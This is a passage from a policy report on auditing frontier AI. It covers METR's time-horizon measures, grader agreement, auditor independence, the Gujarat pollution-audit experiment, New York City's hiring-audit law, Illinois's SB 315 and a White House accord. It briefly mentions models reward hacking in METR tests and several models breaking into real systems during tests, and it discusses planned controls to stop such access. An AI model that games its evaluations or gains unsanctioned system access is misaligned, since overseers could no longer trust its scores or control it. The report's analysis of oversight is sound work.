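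Even an accurate time horizon can be misleading about the size of an improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

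METR expanded its tests again in November. The full title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one judgement task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

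These tasks are closer to real research than bugs with known answers are, but a person has to judge whether the work is good. Researchers at another organisation might have found a use for some of the evaluations that METR's staff rejected. To find out, METR could ask a second group to grade the same work without seeing the first group's scores.

The two groups' rate of agreement would need careful interpretation. If each group rejected nine in ten evaluations at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Statisticians therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

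κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the groups agreed on 91% of the evaluations, κ would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A standard for judgement-based tests could require testers to publish κ with the score.

Reviewers do not always need to agree on an exact score. The French institute in the international network advises testers with limited resources to begin by asking which results would change a decision. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.4 would have been below the limit whether METR counted reward hacking as success (13 hours) or not (six hours). With an eight-hour limit, the decision would have depended on that choice. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the decision would depend on it under any limit between 11.3 and 270 hours, so the developer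 or regulator setting the limit would have to choose the scoring rule before the test.

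## Whether auditors are independent and their findings have consequences

An auditor with a complete record and an agreed scoring rule still has to be willing to report a bad result. In most industries the audited company chooses and pays its auditor and decides whether to rehire it, so an auditor who wants the work has a reason to be lenient.

Suppose companies pay $1 million for an annual audit, and renew a lenient auditor's contract 90% of the time and a strict one's 50% of the time. The lenient auditor can expect nine more years of work (0.9/0.1) and the strict auditor only one (0.5/0.5). An auditor therefore loses $8 million in expected future fees by being strict, which gives it a financial reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe.

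In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They warn that many AI assessors are small organisations that could easily come to depend on one developer's contracts.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

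*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors would be more honest if the companies they audited no longer chose or paid them. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required its dirtier factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, sample the air and water, and report to the state's pollution regulator.

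Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

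The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half carried on as before. For the rest, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
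- In the second year they linked pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

To find out what auditors did under the old system, the researchers also back-checked some of the unchanged plants without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles (mostly soot and dust). The back-checks found that 41% were. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, which let plants pass without the readings looking suspiciously low.

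| Measurements near the end of the experiment | Plant chose the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some firms worked in both groups at once and reported more pollution at the plants they had been assigned, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

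About six months after the last audits, plants with assigned auditors also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because they polluted water less. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

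Only the dirtiest plants improved in response to honest reports, probably because those plants were the most likely to face serious penalties from the regulator. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half faced a closure warning or a power cut in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for readings more than ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and back-checkers might eventually have started colluding with auditors.

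### What carries over to AI

Gujarat had certification, a three-year limit on repeat work and penalties for false reports before the experiment began, but they weren't enough. In the earlier example, the three-year limit would cut a lenient auditor's expected future work with one client from nine years to 1.7, and a strict auditor's from one year to 0.75, so strictness would cost the auditor about one year's fee instead of eight. But a reputation for leniency can still win an auditor work from other clients. Proposals for AI audits that rely on the same safeguards but let the company choose its auditor could fail in the same way.

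Audits in Gujarat were cheap and unusually corrupt, and nobody has shown that AI auditors invent results. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply elsewhere, and that reputation may matter more where there are few auditors. But they also cite research on credit-rating agencies, which are few and well known. That research compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

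METR took no payment for its reviews of Anthropic, but it depended on the company for access. A central fund would not remove that dependence, since a developer could pay its share and still refuse a particular reviewer access. Even in Gujarat, roughly three in ten eligible plants submitted no audit, regardless of who chose the auditor.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. OpenAI's four assessors have different specialities, so one drawn at random to examine misaligned behaviour could be an expert in something else. A fund could instead draw from a separate list for each subject. It could also assign an auditor for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest when auditors need time to learn a client's books.

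Back-checks would be easier for some AI tests than for pollution. A second team can rerun a benchmark on the same saved model, whereas a factory's emissions will have changed by the time someone checks them two weeks later. But a checker can't repeat a measurement to verify a judgement such as METR's estimate that AI accounted for 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with the checker on such judgements, they might try to guess the checker's opinion.

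Checkers should repeat part of every AI audit, because an auditor might perform only a few audits a year. A Gujarat auditor took many readings, so a 20% chance of a check on each was a serious threat. If an AI auditor performed two audits a year and checkers picked a fifth of all audits, it would escape checking in 64% of years (0.8²). Checkers also couldn't look for the suspicious clustering of results just below the limit that exposed Gujarat's auditors, because there are too few frontier audits to show a pattern. Anthropic's figure of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 may be an honest estimate.

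### A common fund

In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited company did not hire its auditor directly. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI developers instead pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

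The larger contribution would pay for dozens of audits at $1 million each, so finding qualified people would probably be harder than finding the money. Control of the fund is a bigger worry. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the first money, but the Forum is the developers' own association. If payment were voluntary, a company could also stop contributing after a harsh report. A compulsory levy would prevent that, and a law could require developers to admit whichever assessor the fund picked. A developer might still need to object to an assessor that worked closely with a competitor. The fund could hear such objections without letting the developer name the replacement.

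### Shares, job offers and credentials

Many people who understand frontier models used to work for the companies that build them, and may own shares they can't yet sell. An evaluator with $2 million in a developer's shares would lose $100,000 if a critical report lowered the share price by 5%. It is simple to ban an audit firm from investing in its client, but banning every former employee with shares from auditing could exclude some of the best candidates. A firm might instead keep them off audits of their old employer.

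Job offers create a similar conflict, because an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may not want to embarrass it. Cooling-off periods make people wait before joining a company they have reviewed. American law, for example, bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. A year's wait would be expensive for AI evaluators, since developers pay so well, and it might discourage people from becoming evaluators. An employer could reduce that cost by paying evaluators during the wait.

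Accreditation addresses competence. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, says clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argues that people will always suspect bias in a "pay-for-play business", so accreditors need to oversee the auditors. Brown and Sullivan sell such services and could benefit if accreditation excluded weaker competitors, but the problem they describe is real. Still, Gujarat's auditors had certificates, so accreditation would need to be backed by inspections.

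Fathom also notes that nobody has settled who is liable if a system passes an audit and later causes harm. The threat of a lawsuit would make careless auditors more careful, but unlimited liability could keep good ones out of the field. Insurers also have little basis for pricing the risk.

### The American accounting board

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The board registers audit firms, inspects their work, investigates them and can fine them. A compulsory levy, mostly on listed companies, pays for it. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

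The board's record is mixed. It found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board tends to pick riskier audits, so these percentages overstate how often ordinary audits fall short, but they are high for a profession with detailed rules and two decades of inspections.

Inspections seem to help. In 2016 the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies. Some worked in countries that let the US audit oversight board inspect them, and others in countries that refused. Auditors open to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' controls and doubts about whether their clients would survive.

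Overseers can have conflicts of interest too. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board's inspectors planned to examine. KPMG used the lists to improve its paperwork before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 it agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over this and over employees cheating on training exams. A similar board for AI would recruit from an even smaller group of experts, so it would need cooling-off periods for its own staff. It would also need standards to inspect against, but each AI auditor still largely agrees on standards with the client.

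### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City already requires some AI audits. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), in force since July 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Each year the employer must have an independent auditor measure how the software treats people of different races and sexes. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the software.

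The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the software unless another law stops it.

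Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 students to look for the required documents as a job applicant would. Among 391 employers, they found 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or can overrule a human's conclusion, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions.

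Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or has nothing to report. As in Dye's theory of disclosure, an employer that hides a bad audit looks the same as one with no software to audit. The employer also has a financial reason to hide the audit, because the fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit could help someone win a much larger discrimination claim.

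### What the hiring audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law. By November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports. The city kept no central collection, and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

Just over half of the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' earlier sample, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, because the first figure counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, an average of about 30 per report. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 71% of reports would contain at least one low ratio.

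Even the good ratios are doubtful, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives the women a ratio of 0.9, and that the auditor doesn't know the sex of another 50 applicants. If all 50 were women whom the software rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45/150 and their ratio 0.6. If all 50 were women it selected, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that in the worst case 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

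Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The rules let an auditor use artificial test data when there is too little real data, and at least one auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. An auditor may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

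One auditor awarded "passes" even when the race or sex of most applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed anyone. The auditor may have been too lenient, or its clients may not have published the audits they failed.

### One violation or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department that enforces Local Law 144. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the audit covered the first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews.

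The department examined 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, the Comptroller explained in a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). It relied mainly on complaints, but applicants can't complain about software they don't know an employer is using.

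DCI, which performs many of these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, says the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no action the city had taken against an employer under the law.

A related approach is to prohibit the harm directly. Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, that prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment and require employers to give notice. Under such a rule, a bad audit result has a legal significance that it lacks under New York City's law.

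### Illinois from 2028

Illinois has also passed the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), requires an audit every year from 2028. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53, so large developers will find it much harder than New York's employers to claim that the law doesn't apply to them.

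The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer can hire someone else the following year, so the auditor still has the incentive in the $8 million example. The Act doesn't require auditor rotation, a cooling-off period or accreditation. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must list any conflicts of interest in the report.

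The auditor has to decide whether the developer substantially complied with the Act's main requirements, including that it follow its own safety framework. A company with a vague framework will easily meet this requirement. The Act also calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI auditors mostly lack the kind of standards that accountants have.

One part of the audit could be more demanding, because the requirements include a ban, like California's, on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor checking compliance should therefore compare the developer's public risk summaries with its internal results. If the developer had published the best of ten scores and concealed a much more worrying one, the auditor would have grounds to object. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes,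 though it can require the auditor to read them on its premises without copying them or even taking notes.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Act also allows redactions when either office asks for access to the report. Another clause exempts any unredacted report they hold from freedom of information requests, so the legislators evidently expected officials to see one sometimes. But the Act does not clearly entitle them to one, so the Attorney General, who decides whether to prosecute, may have to rely on a copy the developer has redacted.

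### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord contained four commitments but no dates, according to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026). In early December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates.

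By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls to monitor models' alignment and keep them from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Preventing such access is a sensible priority after a year in which several models broke into real systems during tests. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

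The auditor may therefore start work a month before the company must have its standards in place. Each company hires its own auditor, and the announced commitments set no common criteria, no deadline for finishing an audit and no duty to publish the result. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary. But the accord covers the whole country and starts a year before the Illinois audits, so it could give auditors useful practice.

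The Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document, if the state accepts that the federal audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to its own. The accord probably wouldn't qualify in its present form, because it doesn't require anything, but a later federal rule based on it might.

### What a bad finding costs

| | Gujarat experiment | New York City's Local Law 144 | Illinois's SB 315 | White House accord |
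|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | Researchers, at random | The employer | The developer | The developer |
| Criteria | Legal pollution limits | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | The Act and the developer's own framework | No common criteria announced |
| Who sees the report | The regulator and the plant | The public sees a summary | The public and state officials see a redacted copy | No publication rule announced |
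| Cost of failure | Fines, closure or loss of power and water | $500 to $1,500 a day for skipping the audit; nothing for a bad ratio | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | No penalty announced |

In Illinois, an unfavourable audit report does not by itself lead to a fine. The Attorney General would have to sue, perhaps using the report to show that the developer had failed to follow its framework or had misled the public. A developer that skipped the audit would face the same maximum fine.

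These fines, like California's, are small compared with the cost of acting on a bad finding. Suppose a developer earns $12 billion a year and expects a new model to raise its sales by 10%. Delaying the launch for a month to fix a fault would cost it about $100 million in revenue, a hundred times the largest fine for a first violation. The EU's fines, which can reach 3% of global turnover, could exceed the cost of that delay.

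Bad publicity may cost a developer more than the fine if customers can understand the redacted report. Koivula and Tlaie also hope that insurers will charge less for well-audited systems, though they concede that worldwide AI risks are hard to insure and that lower premiums would depend on strong liability laws. In Gujarat, the plants most likely to lose their electricity reduced their pollution the most, but SB 315 gives Illinois officials no comparable power to stop a developer from releasing a model that fails its audit.
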